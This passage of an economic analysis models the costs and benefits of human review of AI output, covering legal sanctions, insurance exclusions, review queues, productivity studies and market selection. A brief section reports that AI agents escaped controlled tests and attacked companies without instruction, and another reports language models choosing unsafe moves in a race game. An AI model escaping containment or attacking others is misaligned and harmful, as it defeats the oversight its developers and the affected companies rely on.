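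Sanctions for errors in AI-assisted briefs vary widely. A Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports. An Illinois court imposed $50,000 on a law firm and $10,000 on one of its lawyers. Other partners had reviewed the Illinois brief without catching the errors, and the lead lawyer said that checking the cases wasn't part of his final review, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*.

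The client can bear the largest loss from a lawyer's error. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a defence lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. After he filed more false citations, the court entered a default judgment against his client and ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The lost case counts towards the lawyer's L only if the client recovers the loss from him or takes its business elsewhere.

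A firm's expected loss from a sanction is the amount of the sanction multiplied by the chance that someone notices the error and a court acts. Suppose checking a citation costs $5 and always exposes a false one. If 2% of citations are false and each sanction is $500, checking saves the firm money only when a false citation has more than a 50% chance of being sanctioned. If 17% are false, a chance of about 6% is enough.

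That chance is unknown. One public tracker has counted 2,203 court cases with AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The tracker can't include false citations that nobody noticed, and there is no count of unchecked filings to compare its total with. Lawyers are probably more likely to be caught than most firms, because their opponents have a reason to read the filing closely. Even so, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) calls sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied". Many of the people involved also have no professional reputation to protect. In Canada, about 81% of decisions involving AI hallucinations concern people representing themselves, according to sud.ua's *Canadian Lawyer Fined $31,000 for Fabricated AI Court Precedents*.

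### Insurance

Insurance lowers L unless the premium depends on whether the firm checks its AI system's work. In the invoice example with a 5% error rate, an insurer that paid 80% of each $500 loss would reduce L to $100 and raise k from −$0.25 to $7.95. If the insurer then excluded AI errors from the policy, review would again save the firm more than it costs.

Insurers are now introducing exclusions for AI-related damage. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that US insurers can use to exclude generative AI from different parts of general liability policies. One applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away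 From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Cyber insurers have instead mostly clarified how their existing policies apply to AI (Reuters, in Carrier Management, 2026).

An exclusion encourages review only if the firm knows about it. Many companies have lost cover for AI without realising it, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). The firm must also be able to pay. A company with $1 million in assets can't lose much more than that, so for larger claims an exclusion may leave victims without compensation and barely change the firm's incentives.

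Some insurers sell separate AI policies. PYMNTS gives limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars. We can't calculate a loss per error from these ranges because they don't show which premiums go with which limits, or how much AI work is insured. It would be more useful to know the discount an insurer gives for human review. If the discount exceeded the cost of review, the firm would keep its reviewers even when k was otherwise positive. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan suggest that premiums may come to depend on how well a firm governs its use of AI, which could produce such discounts.

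### The cost of halting work

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had escaped controlled tests and attacked companies without direct human instruction. According to Carrier Management, the incidents caused no reported damage. The developers still suffered losses from pauses in training, a shelved release and official inquiries. A firm's loss from an error can therefore exceed the damage to everyone else.

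There seems to be no public estimate of what these measures cost. An estimate would have to include the profit lost by delaying a product, excluding profit on sales that were only postponed, and the costs of idle staff and computers and of responding to investigators. It would apply to developers, whereas most firms only use AI systems. For a firm that processes invoices, the cost of switching off its AI system for a week depends largely on whether it still has people who can do the work.

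### Legal duties as a floor

A legal duty can keep review in place even when k is positive. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use, including by overriding their output or stopping them. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a firm could often replace approval with monitoring and still comply. The EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so there is no enforcement record yet from which to estimate the chance of a fine.

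The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. In the invoice example with an error rate of 2%, dropping review saves 8.9% of revenue. If a large firm had the same costs in a high-risk use that made up its whole business, it would save more in a year by dropping review than it would lose to the maximum fine, even if the fine were certain. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which would be a much stronger deterrent.

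Professional rules may set a stricter minimum for human oversight than Article 14, which mostly requires that someone be able to intervene. *Commit or Abstain?* describes two proposals that would require someone to check the output itself. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations.

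### Losses too rare to estimate

The largest gap concerns rare failures that cause enormous losses. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, identifies the maximum possible loss, the average size of losses and insurers' limited information as the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, according to aicentral. A failure in a widely used AI model is harder to insure because it could produce thousands of claims at once. One industry report puts direct losses from a severe event at around $100 billion, but *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Insurance Business) notes that this is a scenario, not a forecast.

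Such losses can determine whether review saves the firm money. Suppose a firm processes a million invoices a year with an AI error rate of 2%, so that k is $8.90. Without review, ordinary errors would cost it an average of $10 per invoice. A 1% chance each year of a failure that costs $2 billion would add $20 per invoice to the expected loss, twice as much as ordinary errors. If reviewers would prevent 60% of such failures, k falls to −$3.10. But if the chance of failure is only 0.1% a year, k is $7.70, and review again costs the firm more than it saves.

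The firm can't tell from its own history which of these is true, because ten years without such a failure are likely either way. The chance is about 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. Ruling out an annual risk of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 years of records without a failure. Insurers could instead combine one year of records from each of 300 firms, but this works only if the firms' failures are independent, and firms that use the same AI model may fail together.

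A firm with $200 million in assets would bear at most a tenth of the $2 billion loss. Even if it knew the annual risk was 1%, it would count only that tenth, and k would again be $7.70.

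## What is gained by acting without waiting for a person

A firm that drops review also gets its results sooner. The invoice example set the value of the time saved, the delay cost (vd), to zero. Its two factors are largely unrelated, because the time that review adds (d) depends mainly on how the firm organises its reviewers, while the value of each unit of time (v) depends on the firm's customers, its rivals and the rules of its market.

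Suppose an AI system reads an invoice in two seconds and a clerk checks the result the next morning. The check makes the process thousands of times slower, but if the invoice is due in 30 days, the firm pays on the same date either way, so v, the value of the extra speed, is zero. In some stock trading, by contrast, a computer that reacts a few millionths of a second late loses the trade, and no person can check an order in that time.

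### Queues for review

The time that review adds includes both the check and the wait for a free reviewer. The wait depends on two rates, which Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, call G and H. G is the number of decisions per hour that need approval, and H is the number that people can properly check per hour. If tasks arrive at random and checks vary randomly in length, the standard queueing formula for the average delay in hours is

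**d = 1 ÷ (H − G)**

Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes per check on average, so H is 10.

| Tasks arriving per hour (G) | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average delay, including the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

Between the first row and the fourth, the AI system's output grows by 90% and the delay grows tenfold. This happens because tasks sometimes arrive in clusters, and a reviewer with few idle minutes takes a long time to catch up. More regular work shortens the queue, but the delay still grows faster than output. If every check took exactly six minutes, the average delay at nine tasks per hour would be 33 minutes instead of an hour.

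A firm can shorten the queue by paying for spare review capacity. When nine tasks arrive per hour, raising capacity (H) from 10 to 11 checks per hour halves the delay to 30 minutes. If capacity costs $10 per possible check, this adds $1.11 to the cost of each task, which is worthwhile if an hour's delay costs more than about $2.22. The review cost (h) therefore includes part of what the firm spends on speed, and a firm that can hire reviewers has no reason to accept a ten-hour queue unless waiting costs it very little.

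Large firms have an advantage because a larger team absorbs clusters of tasks more easily. Doubling both the work and the capacity cuts the average delay by about half. Sending reviewers only the tasks on which the AI system is least confident reduces delay even more. If they see a tenth of the nine tasks per hour, those tasks take under seven minutes on average and the rest don't wait.

When G exceeds H, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. At 12 tasks per hour, the backlog reaches 80 tasks after a 40-hour week, and a new task waits eight hours. The reviewer could avoid this by spending five minutes on each task instead of six. Romanchuk and Bondar expect organisations to favour shorter reviews. Once G is far enough above H, they argue, people approve changes because the automated tests have passed, without understanding what they approve. The catch rate (q) then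 falls and the delay stays short, so a firm's records would show no bottleneck.

Romanchuk and Bondar expect a sudden collapse at some ratio of G to H, but they neither estimate the ratio nor test the prediction. They reason that each decision takes a minimum amount of time to understand. That minimum presumably differs between decisions, though. If so, reviewers would start missing errors in the difficult ones first, and the average catch rate would fall gradually.

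### A company that doubled its output

A software company ran into this problem after June 2025, when its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a code base, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

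At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI may not have caused all of that increase. When the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was a factor of 1.46. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound for other firms because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest.

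Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company dealt with the difference mostly by letting changes bypass people.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

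Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that received a human comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The company was therefore doing more careful review than before, but G had grown far more than H.

The delays are consistent with a queue near capacity. Among changes on which a reviewer commented, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before volume rose sharply, 114 hours at the peak in 2025, and about 73 hours in 2026. These figures include time spent writing code, so they overstate d. Among all merged changes, the threshold for the slowest tenth peaked at 66 hours, then fell as more changes were merged without careful review. If the company had kept reviewing everything as before, the queue would probably have kept growing.

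The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and AI use made no clear difference to it. This is some evidence that the company avoided a sudden drop in quality. But teams usually revert a change only after noticing a problem, and He and colleagues had no records of defects or outages. The results also don't measure what time was worth to the company. Its target counted merged changes, so waiting for a reviewer lowered the number managers were watching, whether or not the delay harmed the business.

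Data from other organisations suggest that this company's experience isn't universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations. The human review rate stayed near 80% for pull requests without detectable AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% when only repositories active throughout are included. Review therefore fell most among the developers who can each raise G the most.

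### How much faster people finish whole tasks

AI may increase the number of pull requests without increasing useful work proportionally. Trials that time whole tasks avoid part of this problem. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though they believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

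That result describes tools from the first half of 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR calls this very weak evidence and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants did not submit some of their tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. Participants who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task took.

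Self-reported gains are larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found a median reported speed gain of 3 times, but a median reported gain in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks that have become quick but matter less. METR doubts even the lower figures, partly because its own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged the effect in the first trial, reported the smallest gains.

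The table converts these results into speed ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that AI makes people faster.

| Source | What it measures | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Working time per task | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| METR, returning developers, late 2025 | Working time per task | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| METR, new developers, late 2025 | Working time per task | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |
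| He and colleagues, to April 2026 | Pull requests per developer | 1.46 | Not comparable |
| METR survey, early 2026 | Self-reported speed | 3 | Not comparable |

AI companies' own figures mostly resemble the last two rows. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Anthropic's internal study found a large self-assessed gain and a rise in merged pull requests per engineer. It also cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which individual gains persisted but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains.

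All these studies compare work done with AI to work done without it. A firm deciding whether to keep review has to compare AI work that waits for a person with AI work that doesn't. The trials can't provide that comparison because they count the developer's working hours but not time spent waiting for a reviewer.

### When microseconds decide

The value of time is easiest to measure where firms compete for the same opportunity and failed attempts are recorded. When the price of a share changes on one exchange, offers at the old price remain on others for an instant. Fast traders race to take them, and the traders who made the offers race to cancel them. Ordinary trading data show only who won, but *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of London Stock Exchange message records from autumn 2015, which also include the attempts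 that arrived too late.

Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute for each of the 100 largest stocks, and these races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds. The average race was worth about £2, but they estimate that the total was roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

Dividing £2 by 5 to 10 microseconds gives £200,000 to £400,000 per second, which is a poor estimate of v. A trader who is a full second late loses only the £2 prize, the same as if it were ten microseconds or ten minutes late. The product vd assumes that every minute of delay costs the same, but in a race delay costs nothing until a rival acts, and then it costs the whole prize. The invoice has the same kind of cut-off, but its due date is weeks away. For both tasks, the firm needs to know whether review will finish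 before the cut-off and how much it loses if not.

Human approval of each trade makes no commercial sense in these races, because it would always come too late and even an instant check at $10 would cost more than the average prize. People can still set limits on a trading system beforehand or switch it off.

The value of speed here also depends on the exchange's rules. Aquilina and colleagues discuss frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval and processes them together, so arriving a few microseconds earlier brings no advantage. They estimate that eliminating these races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. The interval could still be far too short for a person to read an order, so ending the races wouldn't necessarily bring back human review.

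### Customer service, software, cyber defence and the military

Trading records are unusual in showing what the loser missed. A support desk knows how long customers waited, but not which of them left because of the wait. It could estimate how many did by delaying replies to a random sample of enquiries and comparing how many customers stay. Suppose each customer brings in $200 of future profit and an extra hour's wait makes one in 200 leave. Then v is $1 per hour. In the queueing example, at nine enquiries per hour, the delay from review would cost $1 per enquiry, much less than the $10 cost of the check itself. In a live chat, however, the customer may leave after a few minutes, so the firm could lose the whole sale if review delays the reply by an hour.

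In software, He and colleagues measure delay in hours but don't estimate its cost, and METR's survey covers the value of work, not the cost of waiting. That cost must vary widely between changes. Delaying a repair to a shop's broken website by a day costs a day's sales, while the same delay to a minor feature may cost nothing. A firm could let urgent changes skip the queue, as long as developers don't label everything urgent.

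Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, assesses the propositions that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically and more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. If both are right, a person may be too slow to approve blocking an intruder's connection but have plenty of time to approve rebuilding a network. Some urgent actions are also easy to undo. A system could disconnect a suspicious laptop immediately and ask a person an hour later whether to reconnect it, so a false alarm would interrupt someone's work for an hour. The disconnection takes effect before anyone reviews it, so this isn't human oversight as defined here, but it leaves time for a person to approve irreversible steps such as erasing the laptop.

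Military decisions probably vary in the same way, from intercepting a missile within seconds to choosing a target days ahead. Exercises could vary the time allowed for approval and record how often approval comes too late. Estimating v from the results would be harder, because the losses include lives and because acting too quickly can start a fight that nobody intended. The law may also require a person's decision however much is lost by waiting, as in the defence surveillance work described earlier.

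In several of these cases, v also depends on what rivals do. A firm that takes a day to reply loses many more customers if a competitor answers at once than if every firm takes a day. An army's deadline gets shorter if its opponent stops waiting for human approval. The first firm to drop review can therefore increase how much other firms lose by waiting, even if their reviews take no longer than before.

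### The assumed speed ratio of 1.5

Race models often assume that ignoring safety makes a player 1.5 times as fast, as Han and colleagues did. The 1.46 that He and colleagues measured is close to this number only by coincidence, since it compares developers with and without AI. If T is the time an AI system needs to produce a result, dropping review makes delivery faster by a factor of

**s = 1 + d ÷ T**

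A ratio s of 1.5 means that review adds half as much time as production takes. If the AI system takes ten minutes to write a report and review takes 109 minutes, as in GDPval, s is about 12. If production takes 40 hours and review takes four, s is 1.1, so a single assumed value can't represent both cases. If an agent has to ask permission at each of 20 steps and each approval takes half an hour, it spends ten hours waiting, unless it can do other work in the meantime.

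Market share often isn't proportional to speed. If it were, a firm 12 times as fast as its competitor would get 92% of the market, which is implausible if clients won't read the report until next week.

Two experiments in 2026 used the ratio of 1.5 to study how people and AI systems behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 people to play at developing a technology. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner then risked losing everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of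 10%, 60% or 90%.

People played Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered prediction. In a later exploratory analysis, a rival's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. There was weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that being behind made Unsafe play more likely. This result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

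The prize rule may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always play Safe expect 59 points each. If one plays Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead, wins the whole prize and faces a risk of only 10%, for an expected score of about 99. With a maximum risk of 60%, that expected score is about 103. The experiment is therefore much more like the stock-trading races, where a tiny lead wins everything, than like competition between firms that process invoices.

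Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared their choices with the human data. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model also varied much less from game to game than people did from one another.

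These rates are a poor basis for predicting what AI agents would do inside a firm. Pham and colleagues tested in detail whether an eighth, smaller model understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. When they changed the story but kept the same rules, its rate of Unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33%.

Neither experiment varied the speed advantage, so they can't show how much more often players would give up safety if doing so made them three times as fast. Varying the prize rule would be equally useful, for example by dividing the points in proportion to progress. A player half a step behind would then keep nearly half the points, as a slightly slower firm keeps most of its customers in many ordinary markets.

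## How strongly markets favour cheaper firms

A trader who is a few microseconds late loses the whole prize. Most firms with a handicap lose customers more slowly, at a rate that depends on selection strength (σ) and the size of the handicap (κ). The handicap κ is the net oversight penalty as a share of revenue, which is 8.9% in the invoice example with a 2% error rate.

Let s be the market share of the firms that keep oversight. A simple equation for how it changes is

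**ds/dt = −σκs(1 − s)**

This is a version of what economists and biologists call replicator dynamics. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) gives the general form, in which the change in a firm's market share depends on its current share and on the gap between its productivity and the industry average. Here, the average penalty is κs, so firms with oversight are worse off than average by κ(1 − s). The equation follows if their share shrinks at a rate of σ times that gap.

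It implies that the ratio s/(1 − s) falls at a constant rate of σκ per year. When oversight has 90% of the market the ratio is 9, and when it has 10% the ratio is 1/9, which is 81 times smaller. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so

**years from 90% to 10% = 4.39 ÷ (σκ)**

Two values of σ, chosen for illustration and not taken from data, show how much depends on it. At σ = 0.5, a firm with a cost advantage of 10% of revenue grows 5% a year faster than its rival, and the fall takes about 99 years when κ is 8.9%. At σ = 5, the fall takes about 10 years.

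### Growing, closing and copying

Oversight can become less common in three ways: firms without it can grow faster, firms with it can close, and firms with it can drop oversight to copy a rival.

Whether a firm closes depends on its profit margin as well as on κ. Suppose rivals drop review and cut the price of a $100 task by the full $8.90 they save. A firm that keeps review and used to earn $15 per task still earns $6.10, so it can carry on indefinitely. A firm that used to earn $5 now loses $3.90 on every task. If rivals keep the saving as profit instead, neither firm is worse off.

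Firms can also drop review by copying competitors, even if no customer moves. If each firm compares itself with a random competitor, the chance that the competitor has no review is 1 − s. Copying therefore produces an equation of the same shape, and its rate adds to the others. Copying can be much faster than growth because a manager can cancel a check in a week, while a growing firm has to hire people and win contracts. A large firm that copies also changes all its work at once.

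At the software company He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68% within a year of the new output target. With σ = 0.5 and κ = 8.9%, differences in growth between firms would take 30 years to produce the same fall across a market.

In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to separate selection between firms from selection inside them. He also notes that organisations pass knowledge to one another, which genes mostly can't do. His framework doesn't estimate the size of either part, but it explains why data on firm growth alone could miss most of a decline in oversight.

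For the same reason, the imitation strength β in the model by Han and colleagues can't stand in for σ. It applies to a single comparison between two players. If firms make m such comparisons a year and the differences in payoff are small, copying contributes

**σ = mβR ÷ 2**

where R is a firm's revenue in the model's units of payoff. With the paper's β of 0.1 and a safe player's long-race revenue of 2, σ is 0.1 if firms compare themselves once a year and 1.2 if they do so every month. The model has no calendar, so it can't say which is right. Estimates of σ from the growth of firms have the opposite limitation, since they leave out copying altogether.

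### Growth and closure in American factories

The most useful estimates for the first two channels come from Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*. They used about 2 million annual observations of US manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010. They compared each plant's total factor productivity (its output relative to all the labour, capital, materials and energy it uses) with the average for its industry. They then estimated how productivity affected the growth of the plant's workforce over the following year. Their measure of growth counts closures, so it combines the two channels.

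A plant one standard deviation above its industry's average was about 1.5 times as productive as the average. The table shows how much faster such plants grew and the σ this implies for the 2000s.

| Plants | Growth lead, 1980s | Growth lead, 1990s | Growth lead, 2000s | Implied σ, 2000s | Years from 90% to 10% at κ = 8.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech, young firms | 13 points | 16 points | 9 points | 0.23 | About 220 |
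| High-tech, mature firms | 6 points | 5 points | 3 points | 0.08 | About 660 |
| Other, young firms | 10 points | 9 points | 6 points | 0.16 | About 300 |
| Other, mature firms | Just over 5 points | Just over 5 points | Just under 5 points | 0.13 | About 380 |

To get σ, divide the growth lead by the standard deviation of productivity, which Decker and colleagues set at 0.40 for high-tech plants and 0.37 for the others. For young high-tech firms in the 2000s, this is 0.09 ÷ 0.40 = 0.23. The conversion requires four assumptions:

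1. A plant's share of employment grows at the same rate as its share of the market.
2. A productivity lead of 10% is worth a cost advantage of 10% of revenue. This is roughly true if plants pay the same prices for their inputs and have thin margins.
3. Growth is proportional to the lead, so an estimate based on a gap of about 40% also holds for a gap of 8.9%.
4. Productivity causes the growth, and no third factor, such as a good manager, causes both.

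If these numbers apply to oversight, the growth and closure of firms is far too slow to eliminate oversight within a few decades when it puts firms at an 8.9% disadvantage. Even with the highest value in these data, 0.40 for young high-tech firms in the 1990s, oversight would take about 123 years to fall from 90% to 10%.

They may not apply, because only about 60% to 70% of a productivity lead in these data remains a year later, while a firm that drops review saves money every year. Firms have more reason to expand when an advantage will last. If expansion is proportional to the advantage's total future value, discounted at 10% a year, a permanent advantage produces about four times as much growth as one that shrinks by 35% a year. That would raise σ to between 0.3 and 1.7, and the fall would take between 30 and 160 years.

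Employment is also a poor measure of the effect of this saving, because a firm that dismisses its reviewers may gain market share while employing fewer people. And when a plant's productivity falls back, it needs more workers to produce the same output, so some of the employment growth in the table may not reflect extra sales.

Another difficulty is that productivity figures usually measure output by its sales value, so a plant that passes its low costs on to customers as lower prices looks less productive than it is. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this by studying industries in which they could observe each producer's quantities and prices separately. They found that plants that produced more from the same inputs charged lower prices. Earlier studies had not separated the effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and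 so had underestimated both. This suggests that σ is higher than sales-based productivity implies, although Decker and colleagues got broadly similar results with a second measure that reflects only efficiency and demand.

If customers will pay extra for a human check, a firm that keeps its reviewers may survive despite its higher costs. In that case, anyone using the share equation should first subtract the extra revenue from k.

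### Estimates based on sales

Two rougher calculations avoid the problem with employment. The first uses American shops. According to Decker and colleagues, firms with a single shop accounted for half of retail sales in 1977 and a third in 2007. Nearly all of the change came from the growth of large national chains, which were about 30% more productive. The ratio s/(1 − s) fell from 1 to 1/2 in 30 years, or 2.3% a year. If the chains' lead was worth 30% of revenue, σ was about 0.08. The lead was probably worth less, because shops spend most of their money on the goods they sell, and higher productivity may do little to reduce that cost. If it was worth 10%, σ would be 0.23.

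This estimate covers every way chains gained market share, including new chains opening and independent shops closing. It doesn't cover copying, because a family shop can't turn itself into a national chain.

The second calculation uses European data. Secchi, Giulio Bottazzi and others (2010) studied French and Italian industrial firms in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* and found at most a weak relationship between productivity and growth. Dosi and colleagues report that productivity explained about 3% to 5% of the variation in growth in that study, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17 to 0.22. In Dosi and colleagues' own French data, the standard deviation of sales growth is about 20 percentage points and that of labour productivity is about 0.5 on a log scale. Together, these figures imply that a firm with 10% higher labour productivity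 grows about 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points faster per year. If labour costs are 20% of revenue, such a firm saves 2% of revenue, so σ is about 0.35 to 0.45.

That calculation mixes two samples and assumes a value for the labour share, so it gives only a rough size. Still, all of these estimates except the one that allows for permanent advantages are below the illustrative 0.5, and none is close to 5.

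Selection can be strong even when costs explain little of the variation in firms' growth. Firms grow or shrink for many reasons unrelated to costs, such as a lost contract or a successful advertisement. These largely cancel out across thousands of firms, while a small, steady cost disadvantage pushes all the affected firms in the same direction. How long oversight lasts depends on the size of that effect, while the share of variation explained mostly determines how well we can predict what happens to a single firm.

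### A permanent advantage or a single gain

Dosi and colleagues followed 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007 and tested whether a firm's productivity level or the change in its productivity better predicts how fast it grows. Changes in productivity had the larger effect. They concluded that selection is weak in all four countries, though somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

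This result fits poorly with the share equation, which assumes that a firm with lower costs keeps gaining customers until its rivals have none. A cost saving may instead produce a one-time gain in customers. A firm that drops review and cuts its price by 8.9% attracts the customers who care most about price, and the rest stay with their current supplier because they prefer it or can't easily leave. Oversight might then fall from 90% of the market to 70% and stay there. In that case, the eventual share matters more than the speed of the change, and no value of σ describes that share.

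The truth probably lies between the two. A firm that earns more can invest more, so a lasting cost advantage may bring more gains after the first. Telling the two patterns apart would require following the same firms for many years after their costs changed.

### Weaker responses since 2000

American firms responded less to differences in productivity after 2000 than before. Decker and colleagues report that among young high-tech firms, the response fell to about half of its 1990s peak in manufacturing and about two-thirds of its peak across the whole economy. The published version of their study (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) confirms that the response weakened while the differences between businesses grew.

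Equitable Growth's commentary *Should-Read* questions this comparison because the later period includes the 2008–2009 recession and the earlier one has nothing like it. The study controls for local unemployment and allows the effect of productivity to vary with it, and measures such as job reallocation were already falling before the recession. The recession therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, but the plant data end in 2010, too soon to show a full recovery.

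Europe shows a similar pattern. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 19 countries, mostly on firms with at least 20 employees. The rate at which jobs move between growing and shrinking firms fell by 21% on average, and the rate for sales fell similarly. In many countries, firms' employment also became less responsive to their productivity. The researchers estimate that this weaker response accounts for 40% of the decline in job reallocation in German manufacturing.

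The two studies differ on the reason. Decker and colleagues consider the rising costs of hiring and dismissing staff the most natural explanation for the US, but Biondi and colleagues find this explanation unlikely in the German data. When German firms become more productive, they now raise their markups (the difference between price and cost) by more than they used to. The most productive German firms have also moved further towards methods that need less labour.

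A firm that drops human review and keeps its old price gains few customers, so σ for growth is low. But its markup rises by the whole saving, which gives rivals who notice a good reason to copy it. Secchi's study found this pattern in Italy and France, where differences in efficiency led mainly to lasting differences in profit. If firms that use AI behave this way, oversight could disappear from a market even if market shares barely change.

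### How fast practices spread

*Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) studied how 12 innovations spread among large firms in coal, steel, brewing and railways. An innovation took 7.8 years on average to reach half of the firms, with a range of 0.9 to 15 years. Innovations spread faster if they were more profitable or required a smaller investment. If the first adopter was one firm in 20, the average corresponds to a copying rate of about 38% a year, and the share of firms using the old method would fall from 90% to 10% in about 12 years. Copying at that rate is many times faster than growth and closure in the factory data.

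Dropping review requires no new equipment, so it should be faster still. But an outsider can rarely tell whether anyone checked an invoice, while a mine owner can find out that a competitor has bought a new machine. Firms might learn that a competitor has dropped review from former employees, consultants or software suppliers, or they might see only the lower price and guess the cause wrongly.

Management practices can spread slowly even when they are profitable. In an experiment with Indian weaving firms, consultants introduced practices such as regular maintenance and quality records at some plants. When Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years later (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020), many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms.

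About half of the practices had also lapsed at the plants that originally adopted them. Managers gave staff turnover and directors' lack of time as two of the main reasons. Losing half in nine years is a rate of about 7.7% a year, compared with 4.5% a year for σκ in the illustrative case with σ = 0.5. Someone has to maintain human review too, so neglect could remove it faster than competition does. The comparison is loose, because outsiders had introduced the Indian practices, whereas an established habit might last longer.

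### Growth among firms that adopt AI

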